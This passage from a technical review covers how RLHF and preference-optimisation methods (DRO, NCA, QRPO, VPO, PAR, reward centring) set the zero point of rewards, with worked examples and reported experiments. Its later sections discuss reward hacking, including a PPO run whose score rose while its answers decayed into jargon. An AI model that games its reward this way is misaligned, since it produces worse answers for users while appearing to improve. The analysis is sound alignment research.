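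Real prompts also have a vast number of unrated responses, whose total probability can rise or fall to offset changes in the rated ones. The policy can therefore meet its targets for the rated responses even when V(x) is wrong, and the error multiplies the probability of each one by exp((β log Z(x) − V(x))/β). If V(x) is too low by 0.35, this factor is 2 at β = 0.5 and 33 at β = 0.1. The factor is the same for every rated response to a prompt, so the odds between them stay correct. A single value for all prompts, such as BCO's δ, is too low for some and too high for others.

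Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so a developer could try to estimate it by sampling. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre calculate how many samples this would take if rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.1, a usable estimate needs about e^100 samples per prompt. (They round this to 10^40, but it is closer to 10^43.) The correct value of β log Z(x) is five standard deviations above the average reward. A sample of ten would typically put it at only about 1.3 standard deviations above, because most of Z(x) comes from responses with rewards even further out than five.

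### Learning the term with a second network

Richemond and colleagues' Direct Reward Optimization (DRO) trains the policy and a second network, which predicts V(x), on the same squared loss. For a given policy, the best V(x) is the average of r − r̂_θ over the training responses to x. If the data cover every response that the reference policy can produce, the loss has only one minimum, where the policy is π\* and V(x) is β log Z(x), so the two networks can train together without a constraint linking them.

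V(x) resembles the baseline that policy-gradient methods subtract to reduce noise, but here it also changes the average gradient. At the start of training on the rice prompt, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds of B is −0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The policy produces four A's for each B, so the derivative averages zero over its own responses, and a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. In a dataset with equal numbers of A and B, the derivative averages 0.3, so a V(x) that is too low by 1 adds 0.3 to the average gradient towards B.

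Richemond and colleagues designed DRO for data with one scored response per prompt, but their proof does not cover such data. With one response, a flexible enough network could set V(x) = r − r̂_θ for every training prompt and bring the loss to zero whatever the policy was. The policy can learn from such data only if the value network does not memorise individual prompts. Their experiments do not test this case, because they used UltraFeedback, which has four scored responses per prompt.

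They trained two Flan-T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and had PaLM 2 compare the answers. DRO beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger one. KTO needs thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, so they counted a response as good if its score was above the average of its batch. KTO therefore had less information, and the same response could count as good in one batch and bad in another. They tried three values of β for KTO, and the largest, 5, worked best, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

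One ablation tests whether the zero needs to depend on the prompt. In shorter runs with the smaller model, DRO beat the SFT model 76.6% of the time with a separate value for each prompt and 72.1% with a single value for the whole batch. Sharing one network between the policy and V(x) had a larger effect, lowering the win rate to 57.6% at best. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks and only small models.

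### Estimating the term from the dataset

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, argue that learning V(x) alongside the policy makes training unstable. In their own runs, DRO moved further and further from the reference policy, most of all with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their method, reward partitioning, has no value network. It computes the term from the dataset's responses y_j to the same prompt and their rewards r_j:

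V̂(x) = β log Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r_j/β).

The loss is the squared loss above, with V̂(x) in place of V(x), divided by β².

This formula would be exact if the sum covered every possible response. With only a few responses, V̂(x) is far too low. Putting it into the loss gives each response a target probability of

π_ref(y_i|x) exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r_j/β).

These targets sum to one over a prompt's responses in the dataset, so a policy that met them would produce no other responses. If a prompt has only one response, that response's target is one whatever its reward. If a prompt has four responses with similar rewards, β is 1, and their log-probabilities under the reference policy are −100, −150, −200 and −250, meeting the targets would require raising each log-probability by about 100, including that of the worst response. As printed, the method is closer to imitating the dataset's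 responses than to fitting their rewards.

Faye and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. For Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-4o as the judge, reward partitioning beat DRO in 89.8% of comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts and 58.7% on AlpacaEval prompts. It beat the SFT model in 89.4% and 79.5% of comparisons, respectively.

The ablations by Faye and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the formula. When they kept only a quarter of the responses to each prompt (one response in UltraFeedback), the Qwen model still beat the SFT model 85.8% of the time, although the reward should then have had no effect. Leaving out V̂(x) should change the targets enormously, but it lowered the win rate only from 89.4% to 87.3%. They also report that the trained policy's divergence from the reference policy stayed under control. Either the rewards contribute little to the gain, or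 the code computes V̂(x) differently from the printed formula. They list the need for several responses per prompt as a limitation.

If the responses are samples from the reference policy, the correct estimate of Z(x) is a plain average of exp(r/β), without the extra factor π_ref. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use such an average in a classification method called NCA. Imagine drawing a response from either the optimal policy or the reference policy, with equal chances, and guessing which one it came from. Given the response and its reward, the probability that it came from the optimal policy is

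exp(r/α)/(Z(x) + exp(r/α)).

Here α plays the part that β plays in the RLHF objective, because Chen and colleagues keep β as a separate setting for the implicit reward. The model's own guess is σ(r̂_θ). With K scored responses to a prompt, the loss is

L = −Σ_i [w_i log σ(r̂_i) + (1/K) log σ(−r̂_i)], with w_i = exp(r_i/α)/Σ_j exp(r_j/α).

The minus sign in front applies to both terms. If it applied only to the first, the loss would keep falling as the policy made every response more likely.

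The two terms balance when r̂_i = log(K w_i), which equals r_i/α minus the logarithm of the average of exp(r_j/α). If four responses have scores of 9, 8, 7 and 4 and α is 1, their targets are 0.97, −0.03, −1.03 and −4.03. Scores of 5, 4, 3 and 0 give the same targets. This is right if the four are a fair sample from the reference policy, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt should not matter. But UltraFeedback's responses come from several other models, so even if all four were worse than the reference policy's, NCA would still make one of them more likely.

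The derivation also requires β = 1. When β is below 1, matching the targets can mean assigning impossible probabilities. For the rice prompt with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, fitting B exactly would require a probability of about 1,900.

For pairs, Chen and colleagues let α go to zero, which gives

L = −log σ(r̂_w) − ½ log σ(−r̂_w) − ½ log σ(−r̂_l).

The winner now has a fixed target of log 2, or 0.69, while the loser's implicit reward can fall without limit. In the version of the rice prompt with responses besides A and B, the reference policy gives B a probability of 0.1 and the low policy gives it 0.004. For the low policy, this loss pushes B up with a weight of 0.75 and A down with a weight of 0.05, whereas DPO uses one third for each.

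Chen and colleagues first trained a Mistral 7B model on all four scored responses in UltraFeedback. NCA scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench (7.52 to 7.34) and slightly lower on AlpacaEval (90.3% to 90.6%). People preferred NCA's answers to DPO's 59.4% of the time. A version of DPO that paired the best response with each of the other three did nearly as well, at 58.1%, so most of this advantage may come from using more responses.

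The second experiment used UltraInteract, a dataset of pairs for reasoning tasks. The table gives average scores on eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics.

| | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 24.5 | 56.3 |
| DPO | 25.5 | 50.1 |
| NCA | 35.7 | 57.9 |

NCA made the preferred responses more likely and DPO made them less likely. Chen and colleagues think this explains the difference, since the preferred response to a reasoning problem is often the correct solution. They had already trained the larger model to imitate the preferred responses in this dataset, but not the smaller one. Imitation alone may therefore have produced some of the smaller model's 11-point gain, and the larger model gained only 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that DPO may suit tasks such as summarisation and role-playing better, because the datasets for those tasks contain relative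 preferences and no ideal answers.

### Making the term known in advance

Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that Z(x) has a known value. Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), replaces each reward with its rank R_q(x, y), the share of the reference policy's responses to x that score no higher than y. If rewards vary continuously, the ranks of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however the original rewards were distributed. Therefore

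Z_q = ∫₀¹ e^(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1),

and the loss is

L = E[(R_q(x, y) − β log Z_q − r̂_θ(x, y))²].

Z_q is the same for every prompt. Adding h(x) to the rewards does not change the ranks, so it does not change the loss.

The training responses can come from any source, but a developer must also sample n responses per prompt from the reference policy and score them to estimate the ranks. For a response with a true rank of 0.8, ten samples give an estimate with a standard error of 0.13, whatever the value of β. Even one sample can work, because the estimated rank, though always 0 or 1, equals the true rank on average, and training with a squared loss fits that average. Matrenok and colleagues used one sample per prompt in their main experiments on Magpie-Air, whose answers come from a stronger model, and three per prompt on UltraFeedback.

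They compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, which fits the difference between two implicit rewards to the difference between two scores. They trained 225 models with each method. The first four columns of the table show AlpacaEval 2 win rates corrected for length, in per cent. The last column shows the average share of tests passed by the models' programs for LeetCode problems.

| | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
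|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO was best or tied for best in every column, but it never led the next method by more than three points. Matrenok and colleagues also report less length bias with QRPO. For the Llama model trained on Magpie-Air, implicit rewards rose with answer length under DPO and SimPO but not under QRPO. The UltraFeedback result for the same model, however, suggests that QRPO's answers were long, because the win rate without the length correction was 65.6%, 16 points above the corrected figure.

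Using ranks discards the size of the differences between rewards. With only two possible responses, A has a rank of 0.8 and B a rank of 1, so at β = 0.5 the optimal probability of B is 0.27 instead of the 0.50 given by the original rewards. The formula for Z_q assumes continuous rewards, so here it gives β log Z_q = 0.58 instead of the correct 0.85. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues propose estimating how often each value occurs and computing Z(x) from those frequencies.

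Good responses can become less likely even when the zero is known exactly. At β = 0.1, β log Z_q is 0.77, so training makes a response more likely only if it beats 77% of the reference policy's responses. The threshold is 0.95 at β = 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 0.001. In one preference dataset, the preferred responses had an average rank of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. Training at β = 0.1 made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 0.01 and below, both became less likely.

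Matrenok and colleagues nevertheless got their best chat results at β = 0.0003. They found that training with such small values improves the model quickly at first but later degrades it sharply, because nothing in the loss controls where the lost probability goes. For models that must handle many tasks, they recommend a larger β and several rounds of training with an updated reference policy. Updating the reference policy also keeps the ranks informative, since a much improved model's responses would outscore nearly all of the original reference responses.

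*Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss open language model trained with a length-normalised version of QRPO, using ten reference responses per prompt. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the next version, which was trained with DPO on newly sampled responses. The 70B model was first trained with DPO on a fixed dataset.

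## VPO: a choice of zero that becomes an imitation term

QRPO and the other regression methods need β log Z(x) to set their targets. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO, which adds the same quantity to the preference loss as a measure of the value the best policy could achieve under the fitted reward. The size of this term depends on where the reward's zero is set, and that choice produces a gradient on the policy.

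### Optimism and pessimism

A limited set of comparisons leaves many rewards uncertain. Suppose raters have compared only A and B, and a third response could be better or worse than both. If developers can collect more comparisons, optimism makes sense. They can assume the third response is good and try it, because the next ratings will correct a mistake. If the data are fixed, nothing will correct an overestimate, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward may exploit it. Pessimism, which assumes that uncertain responses are bad, is then safer.

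The usual way to apply either principle is to compute a confidence interval for each reward and act on its upper or lower end. Cen and colleagues consider this intractable for large language models. They instead add a term to the loss that fits the reward:

L = E[−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] − s α J\*(r), with J\*(r) = max_π J(π) = E_x[β log Z(x)].

The sign s is +1 when new data can be collected and −1 when the data are fixed, and α sets the strength of the term. Among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, the term shifts the choice toward those under which the best policy scores higher if s is +1 (optimism) or lower if s is −1 (pessimism).

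### The value moves with the zero

As written, this loss has no minimum. For the rice prompt, rewards of 1.00 and 1.69 give J\* = 1.235. Adding ten to both raises J\* to 11.235 but leaves the likelihood of the comparisons unchanged. Raising all the rewards by the same amount therefore lowers the optimistic loss without limit, and reducing them all by the same amount does this to the pessimistic loss.

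Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this version of the term does not affect which policies the fit can produce. The likelihood depends only on the policy's implicit rewards, and J\* depends only on the shift, so improving one never requires changing the other.

Cen and colleagues remove the freedom by choosing a calibration policy, π_cal, and allowing only rewards that average zero over its responses. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, get the same result by subtracting that average from the value:

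J\*(r; π_cal) = E_x[β log Z(x) − E_{y∼π_cal}[r(x, y)]].

A term h(x) now adds the same amount to both parts, so it cancels. For the rice prompt with π_cal = π_ref, the calibrated value is 1.235 − 1.139 = 0.096, and adding a constant to the rewards does not change it.

### From calibrated value to imitation

The rest of the derivation uses the identity r(x, y) − β log Z(x) = r̂(x, y), where r̂ is the implicit reward of the policy that is optimal for r. Since β log Z(x) is the same for every response, it can go inside the average over π_cal:

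J\*(r; π_cal) = E_{x, y∼π_cal}[β log Z(x) − r(x, y)] = −β E_{x, y∼π_cal}[log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Substituting this into the loss gives

L = E[−log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l)] + s α β E_{x, y∼π_cal}[log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

This is the DPO loss plus one term, and computing it requires neither Z(x) nor a separate reward model. The new term's gradient is s α β E_{y∼π_cal}[∇log π_θ(y|x)]. With fixed data, s is −1, and the term pushes up the log-probability of π_cal's responses, as supervised fine-tuning on those responses would. With new data, the term pushes that log-probability down.

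This happens because value is now measured relative to π_cal, so one way to lower the best policy's value is to raise the rewards of π_cal's responses. When a policy represents rewards as log-ratios, raising those rewards also raises the responses' probabilities.

### Candidates for the calibration policy

If π_cal is the reference policy, the calibrated value is β KL(π_ref‖π_θ). The pessimistic version then penalises the policy for giving low probability to any response the reference policy would generate, including responses that no rater has seen. If π_cal is the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset, the pessimistic version is DPO with an imitation term, similar to those in ORPO and other losses without a reference policy.

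The rice prompt shows how much the choice matters. The derivative of the calibrated value with respect to the reward gap between B and A is π_θ(B) − π_cal(B), so pessimism moves the policy towards π_cal and optimism moves it away. B has a probability of 0.50 without the extra term, and the table gives the optimum with α = 0.2. The table includes rejected responses because Cen and colleagues used them in their online experiments.

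| Calibration policy | Its probability of B | Optimum with pessimism | Optimum with optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Rejected responses | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Preferred responses | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Pessimism makes the policy more cautious about B when π_cal is the reference policy and more confident in B when π_cal is the set of preferred responses. The two cases have the same comparisons, sign and α, and differ only in the choice of zero.

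The term also breaks DPO's tie between the high policy and the low policy, which give B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.004. With π_cal = π_ref, pessimism adds 0.16α to the loss of the high policy and 0.91α to that of the low one. If the only verdict is that B won and π_cal always answers B, pessimism adds −0.69α and 1.61α respectively. With either choice of π_cal, pessimism favours the high policy and optimism favours the low one.

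The same contrast appears in a single training step. In the earlier example with gradients g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), DPO changed the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses by −1 and −3. On the same scale, with α = 0.6, pessimism with preferred responses changes them by +0.2 and −0.6, while optimism with rejected responses changes them by −3.4 and −9.0. Optimism with rejected responses therefore lowers both log-probabilities more than DPO does. Like the DPO loss, its loss has no minimum when a pair has only one verdict.

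### What the guarantees assume

For fixed data, Cen and colleagues prove that the trained policy solves

max_π min_r [J(r, π) + (1/α) ℓ(r)],

where J(r, π) is the KL-penalised objective for reward r, ℓ(r) is the preference loss and r ranges over the calibrated rewards. The policy is therefore the best response to an unfavourable reward that still fits the comparisons reasonably well. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, from the same month, starts from this kind of worst case. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) subtracts the reward of a "baseline policy", which has the same role as π_cal, and its subtitle describes the SFT loss as an implicit adversarial regulariser.

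The guarantees assume that the true reward is a linear function of d known features, with bounded coefficients, and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. With a fixed dataset of N comparisons, the bound on the trained policy's shortfall from the optimal value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, provided the data cover the features of the optimal policy's responses well. The bound also grows with the distance between the average features of the trained policy and those of π_cal, with more weight on directions that have little data.

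With new data, the total shortfall over T rounds, called the regret, is at most of order

exp(2C + C/β) √(κdT), with κ = max π_cal(y|x)/π_ref(y|x),

where C bounds the coefficients and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore falls as 1/√T, the standard rate for problems of this kind. But the constant can be enormous. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 160,000. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) takes its title from this kind of exponential dependence on the size of the reward.

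The constant also depends on π_cal. If π_cal is the reference policy, κ is 1. If π_cal always gives one 200-token answer whose tokens have an average log-probability of −1 under the reference policy, κ is e^200, and the bound is useless. The theorem also requires π_cal to be fixed in advance and independent of the algorithm. In their online language-model experiments, Cen and colleagues used rejected answers that the policy itself produced, so the theorem does not cover those runs.

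### How a fixed zero can mislead exploration

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs a case in which optimistic VPO avoids the best response. That response has a reward of 1, and two others have a reward of 0. The reference policy is uniform, while π_cal gives the best response more than half of its probability. Each round compares two responses from the current policy.

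The first comparison leaves out the good response with probability 4/9. The data then do not constrain that response's reward, and the optimistic fit sets it to the lowest level allowed. Value is measured relative to π_cal, which mostly gives the good response, so lowering that response's reward raises the relative value of the other two. The next policy gives the good response a probability below exp(−r_max/β), where r_max is the largest reward that the fit allows, and the comparisons continue between the two bad responses.

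Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy's value stays at least 0.5 below the optimal value for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Comparing the policy's responses with those from π_cal would help here, but it fails when π_cal is poor. If the reference policy serves as π_cal and nearly always gives a bad answer, that answer loses to everything, and the comparisons cannot distinguish a very good response from a slightly worse one. Li and Yan also prove a weaker lower bound for this case, a shortfall of at least 0.01 with probability at least 1/64.

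They address this by moving the zero each round, using the current policy as π_cal. Each round compares one response from this policy with one from the previous policy. For a single prompt with a finite number of responses, the regret then grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is T^0.52 at β = 0.1 and T^0.67 at β = 1. In the long run this is faster growth than √T, but the bound has no factor that is exponential in r_max/β. They have not extended the result to many prompts.

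### Experiments

Cen and colleagues first tested VPO on small simulated problems, such as choosing among ten responses with random rewards. They used the reference policy as π_cal and averaged results over 50 runs. With fixed data, VPO came closer to the optimum than ordinary reward fitting at every dataset size. With new data and a suitable α, it had slightly more regret than ordinary reward fitting in the first 100 rounds but less in the long run.

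The experiment with fixed data and real models used multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, with each correct answer paired with three incorrect ones. Two Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL were trained for 3,000 steps. VPO was more accurate than DPO and IPO on all three models. DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps, while VPO's held steady.

Here π_cal was the correct answer to each question, so VPO was DPO plus supervised training on the correct letter. Cen and colleagues attribute the stability to pessimism, but they did not compare VPO with supervised training alone, which might have done as well on questions with one right answer.

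The first online experiment used PaLM 2 models to summarise Reddit posts. A larger model labelled new pairs during training and judged the results. Optimistic VPO, with past rejected answers as π_cal, had a less steady win rate than online DPO but ended with a higher one, and α = 0.1 did better than 0.01. α shrank in proportion to 1/√(1 + steps), which limits the downward push late in training.

The other online experiment started from a Mistral 7B SFT model and split UltraFeedback into four parts. After one round of DPO, the model went through three more rounds of either DPO or VPO, in which a small ranking model labelled new answers. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

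| Round | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: VPO | MT-Bench: DPO | MT-Bench: VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 22.53 | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19 | 22.15 | 7.46 | 7.61 |

VPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after one round, but their scores were equal after the last round. Cen and colleagues took the DPO scores from another paper, and for VPO they reported the better result from two ways of ranking the new answers, so the comparison slightly favours VPO.

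None of these experiments varies π_cal while holding the rest fixed, and Cen and colleagues leave the choice to future work. Li, Oh and Li come closest to testing it. They ran several optimistic methods through the same three rounds of training on UltraFeedback prompts, and two of these methods, XPO and SELM, correspond to VPO with the reference policy as π_cal. The table shows win rates against the starting model.

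| | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, repeated each round | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| VPO | 78.57% | 71.61% |
| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| SELM | 77.56% | 74.19% |

No method led on both models, and VPO did no better than DPO overall. Li and colleagues write the extra terms of XPO and SELM with the same formula, yet their scores differ by about two points, with XPO ahead on one model and SELM on the other. Differences of this size are therefore weak evidence about which calibration policy works best.

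## Centring a learned reward before reinforcement learning

VPO needs no separate reward model, but the older form of RLHF trains the policy on a reward model's scores, whose zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. If the scores enter the objective unchanged and the policy trains on its own fresh responses, centring the scores can make learning less noisy but does not change the optimal policy. If developers first pass the scores through a nonlinear function, the choice of zero point affects the optimal policy.

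### Why a baseline is free

A baseline b(x) is a number that an algorithm subtracts from the reward of every response to a prompt before a policy-gradient update. It drops out of the average update because probabilities add up to one:

E_{y∼π_θ}[b(x) ∇log π_θ(y|x)] = b(x) Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0.

The proof needs two conditions. The baseline must not depend on the sampled response, and the responses must come from the current policy.

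The baseline does affect the noise. With a single parameter, write s for the derivative of log π_θ(y|x). The variance of the estimate (r − b)s is smallest at

b = E[r s²]/E[s²].

For the rice prompt at the start of training, s is −0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the best baseline is 1.55. With that baseline, both responses give the same estimate, 0.11, so there is no noise. The average reward, 1.14, is easier to estimate and does nearly as well, cutting the standard deviation from 0.62 without a baseline to 0.17. A baseline above 3.11 would make the estimate noisier than having no baseline.

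Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each. That average includes the response's own reward, which breaks the independence condition. With K responses, this only multiplies the expected gradient by (K − 1)/K and leaves its direction unchanged. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts.

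The second condition matters more. When responses come from an older policy or a fixed dataset, the baseline changes the expected update, as V(x) does in DRO. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that in this case, with a KL penalty, the correct baseline at the optimum is again β log Z(x).

Some methods move the baseline on purpose. AsymRE lowers it by a constant δ, which adds δ∇log π_θ(y|x) to the update for every response. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) identifies this term as imitation of an older version of the policy. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the weights for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. If a quarter of the answers are right, a correct answer has a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one has a weight of −0.25. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes these to 0.85 and −0.15. The effect of the extra 0.1 averages out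 on fresh samples, but on old samples it acts as supervised fine-tuning, much like the imitation term in VPO.

### Giving the reward model a zero

Early RLHF systems set the zero point of the reward once, before reinforcement learning began. In 2022, for example, OpenAI added a constant to the scores from InstructGPT's reward model so that answers written by labellers scored zero on average. This gives training a sensible starting level, though it does not centre the scores for each prompt.

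The reward's starting level matters most when training uses a critic, a second network that predicts future reward and provides the baseline in algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studies problems that never end, in which each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. Adding a constant c to every reward raises every predicted value by c/(1 − γ), or 100c when γ is 0.99. In one of the paper's examples, three states have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the average reward from each reward changes these values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, so the critic no longer has to learn a large offset before it can distinguish the states.

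The effect is smaller for language models because the reward is usually given once, at the end of the response, so adding a constant c shifts the critic's target by at most c. The constant must be added only once per response. Adding it to every token would make the total shift depend on the response's length, and a positive constant would then reward longer responses.

Offsets cause a different problem when developers combine several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained groups of reward models so that one model's errors would not dominate. They note that taking the lowest or median score is meaningless if each model has its own offset for the prompt. Suppose one model scores A and B at 1.00 and 1.69, and another scores them at 11.10 and 10.90. The lowest score always comes from the first model, so the second has no influence. After centring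 each model's pair on zero, the lowest scores are −0.35 for A and −0.10 for B, and B's lead shrinks from 0.69 to 0.25 because the models disagree. Averaging the models' scores avoids this problem because the offsets combine into a single term for the prompt.

Eisenstein and colleagues centre the scores during reward-model training by adding a penalty:

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l) + η(r_w + r_l)².

(They print the plus sign in an objective to be maximised, where it would push the sum away from zero. The sign is correct in a loss, which is minimised.) For one pair, the penalty fixes the sum of the two rewards without changing the gap between them. But if raters have compared three responses with one another, the three pairwise sums can all be zero only if all three rewards are zero, so the penalty also shrinks the gaps. With this penalty, a reward of zero marks the midpoint of a typical training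 pair, not an acceptable answer, since both responses in a pair may be bad.

Researchers still use this penalty, with mixed results. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies it to a reward model for mathematical reasoning and credits it with separating good solutions from bad ones. Since the penalty does not widen the gap within a pair, any benefit probably comes from making scores more comparable across prompts. In *BaseReward* (2025), Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a reward model for images and text on about 200,000 pairs and raised the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.1. Benchmark scores generally fell, and they dropped the penalty. Their benchmarks test whether a model correctly ranks responses to the same prompt, so a better-placed zero point could not have raised the scores.

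### What a nonlinear function changes

Suppose a developer replaces the reward r with f(r − r₀), where f is an increasing function. The ranking of responses stays the same. The KL-regularised optimum becomes proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(f(r − r₀)/β), and r₀ cancels only if f is a straight line. Two common choices of f are σ and log σ, whose slopes are

- σ(r − r₀)σ(r₀ − r) for σ;
- σ(r₀ − r) for log σ.

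The table gives both slopes at B's reward of 1.69 for three values of r₀, along with the optimal probability of B at β = 0.5.

| r₀ | Slope of σ | Slope of log σ | Optimal probability of B with σ | With log σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.965 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

Without a transformation, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.20 under the reference policy. When r₀ is −2, both rewards are far above r₀, where σ(r − r₀) and log σ(r − r₀) are nearly flat, so the policy stays close to the reference with either function. When r₀ is 5, both rewards are far below r₀. σ is nearly flat there too, as KTO's loss is, so the policy again barely moves. But log σ(r − r₀) is almost equal to r − r₀ there, and subtracting a constant from the reward does not change the optimum.

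Adding h(x) to the reward model's scores now has the same effect as lowering r₀ by h(x). How strongly training updates the model on each prompt therefore depends on an offset that the comparisons could not determine.

### The log-sigmoid and its ablation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transformation with a zero for each prompt. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to some reference response with reward r_ref(x). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). They want a policy proportional to π_ref multiplied by that probability to the power 1/β. Matching this to the KL-regularised optimum gives the reward

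u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

Any offset h(x) appears in both r and r_ref, so it cancels before the nonlinear function applies.

The transformation adds little reward for improving an answer that is already good. Suppose two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the original reward multiplies the relative probability of the better response by about 10, whereas training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01. A reward model is unlikely to measure such small differences reliably, so giving them little weight should reduce reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors to raise its score without giving better answers.

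The choice of zero also matters when developers add rewards for several qualities. One response might beat the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their original rewards have the same sum, but the transformed sum makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely relative to the other. Lowering the reference for one quality makes its transformed reward flatten sooner, so training concentrates on the other quality, whereas moving the zero of either original reward would not affect training.

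For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the SFT model and trained two small predictors of the mean and spread of the responses' rewards. They used the estimated 85th percentile of these rewards as the reference. They then trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at many strengths of the KL penalty. At every distance from the SFT model, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the original, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge.

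Their ablation on the helpfulness task separates the two parts of the method:

| Reward | Result compared with the original reward |
|---|---|
| r − r_ref(x) | no change |
| log σ(r) | worse |
| log σ(r − r_ref(x)) | better |

The first row agrees with the theory and suggests that noise from the reward's level was not limiting PPO's performance, perhaps because the critic already supplied a baseline. For the second row, Wang and colleagues explain that a fixed zero may be too high for some prompts, where the function has no effect, and too low for others, where it flattens too early. They tested only 0, so a well-chosen constant might still work.

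### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use σ instead of log σ. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples M responses from the reference policy and computes

r_PAR = (1/M) Σ_m σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref,m)).

This is the reward model's estimate of how often the response would beat one from the reference policy. It lies between 0 and 1, and an offset h(x) cancels in every term. For the rice prompt, averaging over all possible reference responses gives 0.47 for A and 0.63 for B. The gap between them is 0.17, down from 0.69, so β would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.12 to keep the optimal probability of B at 0.50.

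Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2 2B on UltraFeedback using PPO with a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.005). After one pass through the data, they used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained model's answers with the SFT model's.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Original reward | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
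| Running mean subtracted, divided by standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

When the model was trained on the original reward, its reward kept rising while its answers deteriorated, in one case into a string of aerospace jargon. Subtracting the running mean only shifts the reward and, as the theory predicts, did not help. Clipping limits the reward, but it also failed. The limits move with the running mean, so they can rise with the policy's inflated scores, whereas the fixed reference policy sets PAR's zero point.

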